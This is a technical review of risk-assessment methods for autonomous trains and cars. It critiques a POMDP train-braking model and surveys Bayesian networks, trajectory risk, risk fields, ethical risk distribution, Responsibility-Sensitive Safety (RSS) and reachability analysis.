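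Changing the weights would not fix other problems, which come from adding the variables. Risk is usually defined as probability times severity, so an obstacle that the train cannot hit carries no risk. A sum can still be high in that case. For example, if another train is at critical distance but moving away, the rails are slippery and the brakes are degraded, the score is 9 + 0 + 4 + 1 + 2 = 16. That is "Critical" even though the gap is growing, and it is higher than the 15 for the person directly ahead. The 2025 score also departs from the 2024 paper, whose abstract describes risk in terms of probability and severity, because it mixes the two without computing either.

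Adding points also gives each condition the same effect in every situation. Slippery rails add one point whether the obstacle is near or far. In the earlier example, they doubled the stopping distance. That makes no difference to a train that can still stop in time, but it determines whether a faster train hits the person.

The five variables leave out the obstacle's position relative to the ego track and the train's own speed, both of which the risk profile needed. A person two metres from the rail gets the same score as a person between the rails, unless an earlier stage has removed the bystander. The train's speed enters only through three coarse levels of relative speed. At the braking rate assumed earlier, a train can stop within 60 m from 33 km/h but not from 80 km/h, yet both speeds might count as approaching quickly. The paper gives no boundaries in metres or kilometres per hour.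 An engineer could partly solve the speed problem by defining "critical distance" as anything within the stopping distance.

### Uncertainty and future rewards

The analysis so far assumes that the state is known, but POMDPs are used because it usually is not. Unlike a fixed procedure, the model can weigh the probabilities of different states when choosing an action. Suppose the obstacle at critical distance is either a person or another train, and *p* is the probability that it is a train. Emergency braking carries a penalty of 20 if the obstacle is a person, and service braking carries a penalty of 100 if it is a train. Emergency braking therefore has the better immediate reward when 20(1 − *p*) is less than 100*p*, which is when *p* exceeds one sixth, or about 17%.

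Confusing the crouched person from the European use cases with a rock would not change the reaction here on dry rails at critical distance. A rock scores 13 and a person 15, so both are "High" and both lead to service braking. At close range the confusion matters again, because the rock is only "Moderate".

A POMDP policy weighs future rewards as well as immediate ones, so it might accept a 20-point penalty for emergency braking to prevent a larger loss later. With these rewards, however, a train that knows its true state can choose the best action from the immediate rewards alone. Every printed reward is zero or negative, and if unlisted combinations count as zero, every state offers at least one action with zero reward. A policy that always takes such an action loses no points, and no other policy can do better. When a person is at critical distance, the zero-reward action is service braking.

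The underlying cause is that the rewards penalise only a mismatch between the risk level and the brake setting, not a collision. A train could apply service braking until it hit a person and lose no points, as long as the risk level stayed at "High" throughout. Future rewards can still affect the choice of action when the state is uncertain, because some actions lead to situations that are easier to tell apart. But if engineers want the policy to determine when hard braking saves a life, they would have to add a collision penalty to the rewards.

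### What the simulation measured

Chelouati and colleagues tested the model in simulated episodes, each with a different starting combination of the variables. They report three figures.

An obstacle was present in about 75% of the time steps. The risk level the system estimated from its belief matched the level computed from the true state in about 96.3% of steps. The average reward was about −3.19 per step. In two encounters shown in detail, the train did not brake while the risk was low and began to brake once it passed a threshold.

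The 96.3% agreement is a result about perception, showing that the belief usually recovers the "true" risk level from noisy readings. But that level comes from the same score as the estimated one, so an error in the score affects both equally and does not lower the agreement. If all the weights were zero, every state would be "Low", the estimate would match the "true" level in 100% of steps, and the train would never brake. Similarly, when a person is at critical distance, an estimate of "High" counts as a success whether or not "High" is the right level for someone about to be hit.

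Agreement is also easier to reach on four levels than on 144 states, because many misreadings leave the level unchanged. A quarter of the steps had no obstacle. If the system got all of those right, its agreement on the rest was about 95%. The paper does not separate overestimates, which cause needless braking, from underestimates, which can be fatal.

The average reward of −3.19 is harder to interpret and, without a breakdown by level, is weak evidence about safety. A policy that knew the state and followed the printed table would average 0. If the 3.7% of steps with a wrong level accounted for the whole loss, each would have cost about 86 points, which is possible only if nearly all of them occurred in critical states. The system may instead have lost points by hedging, for example by braking hard when it merely suspected a train. The doubtful "Moderate" row could also explain the loss.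 If the train lost 5 points each time it held its speed or used the service brake in a moderate state, such states would have to make up 64% of all steps to produce the whole loss.

Chelouati and colleagues did not run any other method through the same test. Comparing the model with a simple rule, such as service braking for any obstacle within a set distance and emergency braking within a shorter one, would have shown whether the belief and the policy improve results enough to justify their complexity. The comparison would need to count collisions and unnecessary stops, because agreement with the model's score is not a fair measure of a rule that does not use it. They also consider the model fast enough for real-time use but report no computing times.

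The simulated railway had obstacles in three quarters of the steps, far more than a real one would, so a detection was nearly always correct. On a real line, obstacles are so rare, as in the 1-in-10,000 example, that most detections would be false alarms. The simulation therefore cannot show how often such a train would stop unnecessarily.

Better evidence might resemble a test that *ReSonAte* (2021) ran on simulated cars. The paper uses bow-tie diagrams, which trace a hazard from its causes through the safeguards to its consequences, to estimate the likelihood of a collision as a car drives. It then compares those estimates with the collisions that occurred in the CARLA driving simulator. The comparison could have exposed a wrong formula, but it found a strong correlation. The paper estimates only likelihood and leaves severity for later work.

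Collision rates can also make a bad policy look safe, because they can stay low when other drivers get out of the way. *Probabilistic Decision-Making at Road Intersections* describes this problem for a car with a POMDP. A train's policy would likewise look safer than it is if the simulated person always jumped clear of the train.

### Bayesian networks on rails and roads

Other researchers estimate risk with a *Bayesian network*, a graph in which each node is a variable and each arrow stands for a direct influence. One arrow might run from rain to slippery rails, and another from slippery rails to a longer stopping distance. Each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. A *dynamic* Bayesian network repeats the graph at each time step and links one step to the next. The belief update in a POMDP is a calculation on such a network, to which the POMDP adds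 actions and rewards.

Niu and You (2022), in *Research on run-time risk evaluation method based on operating scenario data*, built a dynamic network for autonomous trains. They derived the parameters to monitor, and the dependencies between them, from the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the train control system should work. Because the probabilities are uncertain, they added fuzzy set theory, which lets a value belong partly to a category. For example, visibility could be "poor" to degree 0.7 rather than either poor or not. They applied the method to a metro accident in Singapore. One past accident can show that the method gives sensible readings when something goes wrong, but not how often it would raise false alarms in normal operation.

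*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that a simplified network can misstate risk when several nodes depend on a common variable. Suppose it rains heavily 10% of the time. In heavy rain, the camera has a 30% chance of missing a person and the brakes have a 30% chance of underperforming. In other weather, both chances are 2%. Each failure then has an overall probability of 4.8%, and a network that treats them as unrelated would put the chance of both at about 0.23%. The correct figure is about 0.94%, four times as high, because heavy rain makes both more likely. The 2025 train model could make a similar error because it links slippery track to worse brakes but gives each sensor reading its own fixed chance of error, whatever the weather.

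Bayesian networks are also the basis of SINADRA, the road-vehicle proposal introduced earlier. The 2025 train paper cites it as an example of dynamic risk assessment for cars. Reich and Trapp set out to imitate how people reason about risk from uncertain knowledge of their surroundings. Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, turned the idea into open-source software with four steps:

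1. Identify the type of situation.
2. Use a Bayesian network to predict what another road user intends to do.
3. Generate a distribution of the paths they might take.
4. Compute the risk from those paths.

SINADRA was demonstrated in the CARLA simulator on the risk that the vehicle ahead will brake. Most methods predict braking from positions and speeds, so they can react only after the other car has begun to slow. SINADRA also uses evidence of what might cause the car to brake. For example, a car approaching a traffic light that has just turned amber is likely to brake, even if its speed is still constant. On a railway, a ball rolling onto the track might provide a similar early warning. The train model has no variable for such evidence, and Chelouati and colleagues leave predicting obstacle movement to future work.

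SINADRA also does less than the train model, because it only estimates risk and leaves the choice of action to other software. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) says such techniques treat the vehicle as a black box and assess what a fault or deviation would lead to in the current situation. For example, weak brakes that are nearly harmless on an empty road are dangerous behind a queue of cars.

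The LADRI framework replaces the hand-built network with machine learning models that learn to predict risk from data. *Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicators (LADRI) for Risk Prediction in Automated Driving Systems* (Patel, 2024) contrasts this approach with SINADRA, which relies mainly on Bayesian inference. Patel trained several kinds of model, including neural networks and decision-tree ensembles, on simulated motorway driving with adaptive cruise control. The models predict ratings for severity and *controllability*, which in automotive safety means how well the people involved could still avoid the harm. Test cases included a car that accelerates without a command, a vehicle ahead that brakes hard, and others that cut in. Features based on time, distance and impact worked best in combination.

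Patel presents this as a way to avoid subjective ratings of severity and controllability. Some judgement remains, since safety engineers can adjust the classification rules and thresholds. A learned model is also harder to inspect than the train score, which anyone can calculate by hand (15 for a person, 17 for a train). LADRI's main users are engineers looking for hazards during development, so a wrong rating is less dangerous than it would be in a moving train.

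*Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) also connects SINADRA's estimates to a car's controls. It passes the predicted behaviour of another road user to a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead. The controller may accept a plan only if the chance of breaking a safety constraint stays below a chosen limit. That limit holds only if the network's probabilities are right, and the design includes an emergency braking assistant for when a constraint is broken. Here the risk estimate restricts which plans the car may follow, whereas the train model uses its score to reward or penalise three brake settings.

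## Risk computed for each possible trajectory in road vehicles

Because a car can steer as well as brake, many planners for road vehicles estimate the risk of following each possible trajectory and choose one partly on that basis. They compute this risk while choosing a trajectory, rather than scoring each obstacle beforehand.

The calculation extends the earlier sum over possible collisions. For a trajectory *u*, it covers every time step *t* of the plan and every road user *i*:

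*R*(*u*) = Σₜ Σᵢ *p*ᵢₜ(*u*) × *H*ᵢₜ(*u*)

Here *p* is the probability that the car and the road user overlap at that moment, and *H* is the harm if they do. A two-second plan in steps of 0.1 s, with five other road users nearby, has 100 such terms.

Adding up the collision probabilities from each time step can overstate the risk. Suppose a car passes close to a cyclist for ten steps, with a 1% chance of overlap in each. The sum is 10%, but a cyclist who wobbles into the car's path will probably stay in it for several steps, so the ten chances are not independent. The true probability of a collision is between 1% and 10%. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) therefore uses the largest value over time instead of the sum. The maximum can understate the risk of long encounters, because driving beside a cyclist for ten seconds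 counts the same as passing in one.

### From a prediction to a collision probability

To compute *p*, the planner needs a forecast of where each road user will be at each time step and how far off that forecast could be. Many planners use a Gaussian distribution, which has a most likely position and a standard deviation around it. The collision probability is the share of the distribution that falls where the car and the road user would overlap.

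Suppose, in one dimension, that a car will pass a pedestrian with a predicted gap of 1 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. They collide if the pedestrian is at least two standard deviations closer than predicted, which has a probability of about 2.3%. Moving the car another half metre away reduces this to 0.13%. If the standard deviation is 1 m, these probabilities rise to 16% and 6.7%. A planner that minimises risk will therefore leave more room for people whose movements are hard to predict, without needing a separate rule about gaps.

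More uncertainty can also lower the estimate, so a vague forecast can make someone directly ahead seem safer than a precise one would. If the person's most likely position is in the middle of a path 2 m wide, the probability of overlap is 95% with a standard deviation of 0.5 m but only 26% with one of 3 m.

For two cars, the planner needs the earlier integral over relative position, heading and speed. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* simplifies the geometry by covering each car with a row of overlapping circles. Two circles overlap whenever their centres are closer than the sum of their radii, which is easy to check. For each relative position, the method finds the range of headings at which each pair of circles, one from each car, overlaps. It then merges the ranges to avoid counting the same collision twice.

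The circles cover slightly more than the rectangular car, so approximating its shape with them can overestimate the collision probability but not underestimate it. The estimate can still be too low if the forecast is wrong.

Each pair of circles also has its own severity function, so a front circle that touches a middle one can represent an impact on the door. When several pairs overlap, the method averages their severities.

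### Speed of computation

Tolksdorf and colleagues found that one estimate took an average of 0.26 ms on a laptop with two circles per vehicle and 0.43 ms with three. Including severity added less than 0.01 ms to the time needed to calculate collision probability alone. The method also needs 1.6 or 6.5 seconds of preparation, which it can complete before the car sets off.

Each estimate is quick, but a planner needs many. A single trajectory with 20 time steps and ten road users requires 200 estimates, which would take about 52 ms with two circles if the computer made them one after another. Comparing 100 trajectories this way would take more than five seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 m. Planners commonly have about a tenth of a second, so they would have to consider fewer trajectories, ignore distant road users or share the work among several processors.

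The researchers simulated five collisions to test whether the risk estimates change with the type of impact. In three of them, a car moving at 50 km/h struck the side of a stationary one. Peak risk was highest when the car hit the door and 43% lower when it hit towards the rear. This order follows from the researchers' choice to give front-to-middle contact a weight of 20 and most other contacts a weight of 1. The test therefore shows that the method can distinguish between impacts, but not that its severities match real injuries.

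The severity function understates how much worse a head-on collision is than a rear-end one. It adds the squares of the two speeds for a head-on collision and subtracts them for a rear-end collision. At the tested speeds of 15 and 5 m/s, this gives 250 and 200 before weighting, so the head-on collision is only 1.25 times as severe. The energy available to deform the cars is proportional to the square of their closing speed, which is 20 m/s head-on and 10 m/s from behind, so the head-on collision should be four times as severe. Engineers can substitute a better function, since the method does not depend on this one.

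### Risk as a cost and as a limit

A planner can include risk in a total that it minimises, or it can reject any trajectory whose risk exceeds a limit. In the first approach, the planner adds risk to other terms, such as delay and discomfort, and chooses the trajectory with the lowest total. The result depends on how the designers weigh harm against time.

Suppose that overtaking a cyclist would save ten seconds and add 0.001 to the expected harm, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible harm. If the designers count one unit of harm as 5,000 seconds of delay, the added risk counts as five seconds and the car overtakes. If they use 20,000, the risk counts as twenty seconds and the car stays behind. With any fixed weight, a large enough time saving will justify the manoeuvre. The designers have to choose a weight, because leaving risk out of the calculation gives it a weight of zero.

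A planner with a risk limit rejects any trajectory above it, however much time that trajectory would save. The controller that used SINADRA's predictions worked this way. But sometimes every trajectory is above the limit, for example when a child runs out just in front of the car, and a planner that has only a limit cannot choose between them. In dense traffic, the car may also stand still because every way forward carries some risk, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

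A risk limit also does not distinguish between the trajectories below it. A planner that ranks those trajectories only by speed will choose a fast one just under the limit over a slightly slower one with a tenth of the risk. A limit that sounds strict for one plan also does not guarantee a safe journey. A car that always drove at a limit of one collision in a million for each two-second stretch would average nearly two collisions per thousand hours.

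Geisslinger and colleagues combine the two methods. Their planner sorts trajectories into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and chooses only from the best level available. Among valid trajectories, it minimises a combination of risk, delay and discomfort. If none is valid, it minimises risk alone, so the car always has a trajectory to follow. The researchers do not set the maximum, because they think society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

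### Risk fields

Some planners use a *risk field*, which gives every point around the car a danger value, instead of calculating a probability for every possible collision. The values peak at other vehicles and rise steeply at the edges of the road. The planner can add up the values along a trajectory, or forbid points above a certain threshold. Because the field usually changes smoothly, an optimiser can also use its slope to find which way to move a trajectory to make it safer.

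The simplest risk fields treat all sides of a vehicle alike, although a moving car is more dangerous to someone in front of it than beside it. *Attention and Risk-Aware Decision Framework for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Tian, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adds a dynamic field that depends on which vehicle is faster. It then gives the combined field to a neural network as an image, so the network can learn where the dangerous areas are.

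Danger values only rank points within the same field, so a point with a value of 4 is more dangerous than one with a value of 2, but neither value is a probability. Most fields also do not separate likelihood from harm. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, also criticise detailed fields for needing a lot of computation when applied to every frame of a large dataset. They add that many fields barely represent how a situation will develop or how uncertain it is, which makes these fields work less well in dense traffic and rare situations.

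### A risk field with a safe corridor

Lu, Lin and Tian (2025), in *Safe Autonomous Lane Changing*, use a risk field as a cost and add a separate limit on where the car may go. For each surrounding vehicle, the value at a point is

risk = (static risk + dynamic risk) × distance factor

The static part is a hill centred on the vehicle, with separate widths along and across its direction of travel. The dynamic part lies ahead of a vehicle that is faster than the autonomous car and behind one that is slower, because that is where the two could collide. It lengthens as the difference in speed grows. At equal speeds it has no length, leaving only the static part.

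The distance factor reduces the value of points far from the car's current position, so danger at the end of a long plan counts for less than the same danger nearby, even if the plan leads straight to it. The field also has no term for mass or vulnerability, so a motorcycle and a lorry that move in the same way produce the same values unless an engineer adjusts them by hand.

Minimising a cost alone could allow a collision in exchange for enough progress, so the planner also builds a safe corridor. At each time step, it grows a rectangle outwards from the car until a boundary or another vehicle blocks it. A straight line and a safety margin must separate the rectangle from every other vehicle. The rectangle is convex (a straight line between any two points in it stays inside), which makes the optimisation much easier.

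The optimiser is an iterative linear quadratic regulator (iLQR), which improves a trajectory in small steps:

1. Start with a rough trajectory.
2. Near that trajectory, approximate the car's motion with linear equations and the total cost with a quadratic one.
3. Work backwards from the end of the plan to find the best small correction to the acceleration and steering at each time step.
4. Apply the corrections in a forward simulation, and bring the car back into the corridor if it leaves.
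5. Repeat until the trajectory hardly changes.

The cost function combines deviation from a reference trajectory, control effort and the risk field. In one example, the cost converged after 60 to 70 iterations. The planner replans ten times a second as traffic changes. Because iLQR makes small corrections to a starting trajectory, it may miss a much better one that differs greatly from it. For example, if the starting trajectory passes a slow car on the left, the optimiser is unlikely to find a safer one that passes on the right.

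Lu and colleagues describe the corridor as a guarantee against collisions, but the guarantee holds only if other vehicles stay within the areas the planner expects them to occupy. A driver who suddenly swerves may enter the corridor before the next plan is ready.

The iLQR planner completed simulated lane changes in 2.84 seconds and 28.6 m. The quickest of the four other planners, which chooses from a fixed grid of paths, took 7.29 seconds and 42.3 m. However, the car averaged almost 10 m/s with the iLQR planner and about 5.4 m/s with the others. At the iLQR car's speed, the quickest of the others would have covered its 42.3 m in about 4.2 seconds, so roughly two thirds of the time difference came from speed. Poor planning may have slowed the car under the other planners, but the comparison does not separate this effect from that of path shape.

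The planner had no collisions in these tests, and neither did a rival that fits polynomial curves. The other three collided in 6.5% to 8.6% of runs. A further comparison, which accompanied tests on a two-lane roundabout with a slow vehicle ahead, an aggressive merging vehicle and a fast one behind, used different rivals:

| Measure | Risk field with iLQR | Potential field | Model predictive control | Random tree search |
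|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance to another vehicle | 4.23 m | 2.87 m | 3.65 m | 3.12 m |
| Collision rate | 0% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Near-miss rate | 0.8% | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| Average computing time | 12.3 ms | 8.5 ms | 45.2 ms | 125.6 ms |

These results are good evidence that the planner is fast enough and keeps its distance in the simulated situations. They are weaker evidence for the value of the risk field, because the planners used for comparison had neither the field nor the corridor. Testing the corridor without the field would have separated their effects. None of the tests included pedestrians, which the researchers leave for future work.

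### A risk field cut into free and blocked cells

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning*, use a risk field as a constraint. They warn that using a complex field directly as a cost takes a lot of computation and can trap the optimiser in a poor solution. Their planner is for *weaving segments*, where an expressway exit closely follows an entrance and drivers cross each other's lanes.

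Their field includes other vehicles' predicted paths. It measures the distance from a point to a vehicle in seconds, and it takes the closest approach along the predicted path:

distance = √(*T*² + 1.72 × *t*²)

In this formula, *T* is the travel time between the point and a position on the path, and *t* is how far in the future the vehicle will reach that position. Suppose a point is four seconds away from a vehicle's present position, but the vehicle is about to change lanes and will be there in two seconds. The distance is 4 for the present position and √(1.72 × 4), or about 2.6, for the future one. Since risk in the field is inversely proportional to distance, the lane change makes the point about one and a half times as dangerous, an increase that a field based only on present positions would not include.

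The planner divides the road into 0.5 m cells for each time step and blocks every cell whose value exceeds 4. It then samples positions from the free cells, connects them into paths, and selects one for efficiency and smoothness. It refines the selected path's shape and speed in parallel. The shape refinement also checks the car's corners, because the sampling treats the car as a point.

The limit of 4 comes from aerial video of real traffic. The researchers selected 30 high-risk situations, with less than three seconds to a possible collision, and used the lowest field value among them. The limit therefore depends on a single situation, and with the rest of the field unchanged, a larger sample could have lowered it but not raised it. When the researchers applied the field to nearly 8,000 three-second recordings of vehicles entering or leaving the expressway, 14.9% exceeded the limit. Far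 fewer manoeuvres than that end in a crash, so a value of 4 indicates uncomfortably close driving more than an imminent collision.

Ma and colleagues tested the planner on 30 cases from the videos, ten of them congested. Computing time averaged 67 to 91 ms, depending on the type of case, just within the usual 100 ms. In the four cases they describe in detail, the planner's lane changes took 31% less time on average than those of the human drivers. In a congested case, a rival planner based on reinforcement learning stayed above the risk limit throughout, while the new planner stayed below it. This is weak evidence of greater safety, because only the new planner was constrained to stay below that limit.

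| | Lu and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the risk field | A cost, with a separate safe corridor | A limit that blocks cells |
| Use of other vehicles' future movement | Shapes the corridor | Changes the field itself |
| Search | Improves one trajectory repeatedly | Samples many positions, then refines one path |
| Tests | Simulated lane changes and a roundabout | 30 expressway cases from aerial video |
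| Computing time | 12.3 ms | 67–91 ms |

The computing times come from different computers and tasks, so they do not show which method is faster.

With a limit of 3, the car was overly cautious, and with a limit of 6, it accelerated and steered too sharply. Ma and colleagues suggest that a higher limit could suit a cargo vehicle with nobody on board. But a collision also harms the people in the other vehicle, who would bear the extra risk without having agreed to it. A single risk value for a trajectory does not show who is in danger.

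### Dividing risk among road users

Suppose an autonomous car is approaching a pedestrian at the edge of the road, with another car coming the other way and a third close behind. The autonomous car can shift left or brake. Shifting left gives the pedestrian more room but brings the car closer to the oncoming driver. Braking exposes the driver behind to a rear-end collision. The table gives invented values for the expected harm to these three people and leaves out the autonomous car's passengers.

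| Person | Shift left | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.0012 | 0.0020 |
| Oncoming driver | 0.0030 | 0 |
| Driver behind | 0 | 0.0025 |
| **Total** | **0.0042** | **0.0045** |
| **Largest individual share** | **0.0030** | **0.0025** |

A planner that minimises total risk shifts left, while one that minimises the largest individual risk brakes, because no one then bears more than 0.0025. Both use the same estimates, and neither choice is an error. The right choice depends on whether a small reduction in total risk justifies a greater risk for one person, and better sensors would not resolve that question.

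Geisslinger and colleagues' planner has a cost function that includes four principles for dividing risk among people. The *Bayes principle* minimises the average risk per person. In the example, this average is 0.0014 for shifting and 0.0015 for braking, so the principle favours shifting. The *equality principle* minimises the average difference between people's risks. This difference is 0.0020 for shifting and about 0.0017 for braking, so the principle favours braking.

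The *maximin principle*, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the greatest harm that anyone could suffer. Unlike the rule about the largest individual share, it ignores probability. Suppose the worst possible outcome is a harm of 0.6 to the pedestrian if the car shifts and 0.4 if it brakes, because braking slows the car. The principle selects braking, even if the chance of hitting the pedestrian while shifting is one in a million.

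This also creates a problem of scale. The harm of 0.6 is more than 400 times the average risk of 0.0014, so with equal weights the maximin principle would dominate the others. The planner therefore shrinks the harm, which lies between 0 and 1, by raising it to a power. In this example, an exponent of 13 reduces 0.6 to about 0.0013. The exponent affects the balance between the principles as much as the weights do.

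The *responsibility principle* gives less weight to the risk of people who helped create the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules. If the pedestrian has stepped out illegally and the planner halves the weight of their risk, the totals become 0.0036 for shifting and 0.0035 for braking. A planner that minimises the total now brakes, which raises the pedestrian's actual expected harm from 0.0012 to 0.0020. The researchers note that a planner cannot tell a careless pedestrian from someone running for their life, and they never let the weight fall to zero.

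The planner estimates harm as the probability of a serious injury, using a model based on American crash data. The sudden change in each person's speed is an important input and depends on the masses involved. When a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The model deliberately excludes age and gender, and it has separate versions for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists.

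In 2,000 simulated scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared this ethical planner with a selfish one that considered only the risk to the autonomous car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner reduced the risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, while those to the car stayed similar. The collisions that occurred gave less support for the ethical planner, because the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar with both planners. This result is also uncertain because there were few collisions.

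The test weighted the principles equally and left out responsibility because the simulated road users did not react to the car. It therefore shows that engineers can program a planner to divide risk, but not which division is right. The researchers want a social consensus to determine the weights.

### Risk from other people's perspectives

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) later applied the idea of dividing risk to a policy that learns by trial and error, using the Bayes and equality principles as costs. It compares this "ethical" mode, which treats all road users equally, with a "selfish" one that counts only the risk to the autonomous car. The policy learns to divide risk during training, whereas Geisslinger's planner compares trajectories while the car is driving.

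In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that Geisslinger's planner estimates everyone's risk from the autonomous car's point of view. They also cite a critic who argued that some of the planner's principles were taken out of context and can conflict, as the Bayes and equality principles do in the example above.

Their own planner estimates two risks for each encounter, one from the car's perspective and one from the other road user's. These can differ because one may have a much poorer view than the other. For example, when an autonomous car overtakes in another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its sensors may show enough room, but the other driver does not know it is coming. The planner represents the other driver's awareness by assuming that they expect the car to follow its planned trajectory, with more or less uncertainty.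 It can minimise the car's own risk, the risk to others or the average of the two, which the researchers call collective risk.

They compared these options in 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 with merging traffic and 65 from recordings of an American highway. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising collective risk raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only the other road users' risk gave the worst overall result, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making the others safer.

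In one left turn, the car that minimised its own risk went ahead of approaching traffic, while the car that minimised collective risk waited. At the T-junctions, the collective car travelled on average only about 1% less far than the other car in the same scenarios. It could also be more assertive when other drivers could predict it well. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers' uncertainty was low, but slowed and took a larger gap when their uncertainty was high.

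Tolksdorf and colleagues set that uncertainty to low, moderate or high by hand rather than having the planner measure it, because models of how other drivers predict an autonomous car are still at an early stage. The neural network that predicted other vehicles' movements often produced physically impossible paths with too much confidence, so the researchers replaced those forecasts with a simple model of constant speed and turning.

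The severity model also limits the result because it calculates collision energy, in which the masses count equally for both parties. It cannot represent how much worse a collision is for a cyclist than for someone in a car, so the percentages mainly reflect differences in uncertainty, not in vulnerability. The simulated road users also continued on their recorded or scripted paths whatever the car did. A real driver might brake when the car pulls out, which could prevent one collision and cause another with the vehicle behind. The planner would not count that second collision because it excludes collisions between other vehicles.

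## Designs without an explicit risk estimate

The planners in the previous section turn forecasts into a risk value, so errors in the forecasts or the weights affect the decision. Two other kinds of design pass no such value to the decision layer. The first sets limits meant to keep the car safe even if other road users behave as badly as can reasonably be expected. The second uses a single trained model to turn sensor data into a trajectory, and any estimate of danger stays inside the model.

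### A worst-case following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed the best-known set of limits, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its target is one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate it cites. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. A mathematical proof about the planner avoids this problem, although the sensors still need testing on data.

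No planner can rule out every accident. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot avoid a collision if one of them steers into it. The researchers therefore aimed for a car that never *causes* an accident, provided that other drivers behave within reasonable bounds.

One of their rules is not to hit the car in front. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as the model allows, while the rear car speeds up during its response time and then brakes only at its guaranteed minimum rate. The smallest safe gap is

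*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² / (2*b*₁) − *v*₂² / (2*b*₂)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the response time and *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during it. The rear car brakes at *b*₁ or harder, and the front car at *b*₂ at most. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*₁ = 4 m/s² and *b*₂ = 8 m/s².

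| Part of the formula | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car's travel during the response time | 10.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance from 21 m/s | + 55.1 m |
| Front car's braking distance from 20 m/s | − 25 m |
| **Smallest safe gap** | **about 40 m** |

At this speed, 40 m is a two-second gap, the usual rule of thumb for drivers. The formula contains no probability. If the gap falls below 40 m, the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more after the response time, and continue until the gap is safe again. The proof is by induction. The car starts from a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, this response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

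A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance, and a situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are too short. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are therefore safe unless they drift towards each other. On an ordinary multi-lane road, the car calculates a separate limit on its own acceleration for each other road user and keeps to the strictest. This requires much less computation than estimating a collision probability for every trajectory, time step and road user.

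RSS also covers pedestrians. With a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², someone standing in a residential street could move 50 cm before stopping, so the car must always be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around them. But the car has priority over someone waiting on the pavement at a red light and can pass at normal speed. If the person steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible for the collision.

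A planner that minimises expected harm might slow down for a pedestrian even when Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does not require it, because a small chance of a death can outweigh a few seconds of delay. RSS limits determine who is to blame for a collision, which matters to courts and manufacturers but does not affect how badly the pedestrian is hurt.

### Planning around everywhere others could be

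*Reachability analysis* is a worst-case method in which the planner computes every place that another road user could occupy during each short interval in the future, given limits on speed, acceleration and steering. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) counts a car as safe if the space it occupies never overlaps with the space others could occupy, and demonstrates the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

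The occupied space grows quickly. The front car from the example is travelling at 20 m/s, and we assume it may brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s².

| Time from now | Distance it may have travelled | Length of the uncertain stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 16–21 m | 5 m |
| 2 s | 24–44 m | 20 m |
| 3 s | 25–69 m | 44 m |

A planner that had to avoid all this space for many seconds ahead would often find no way forward.

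Traffic rules can reduce the area a planner must avoid around another car. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which is to compute everywhere the other car could physically reach and then remove the parts that break a rule, such as the opposite lane where a sign forbids overtaking. The paper's own method removes illegal movements as well as illegal positions. The remaining area is smaller but still contains every legal movement, so the planner is more likely to find a safe trajectory.

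Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, deal with the remaining growth by requiring only the first part of a plan to be safe in the worst case, as long as an escape follows it:

1. An ordinary planner proposes a comfortable trajectory, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The checker computes the space that they could occupy by any legal movement.
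3. It finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car could still escape.
4. From that point, it plans a *fail-safe trajectory* that ends in a safe state, such as standing still in a suitable place.
5. If both parts pass, the car may follow the combined plan. If not, it continues on the last plan that passed, including the fail-safe ending.

In normal traffic, the car rarely reaches the fail-safe part of its plan because a newly verified plan replaces the old one first. Pek and Althoff tested the method on a BMW 7 Series, including with random steering and acceleration commands. They also measured how often the method would intervene in recorded city traffic. They concluded that it could greatly reduce accidents without making the car too cautious.

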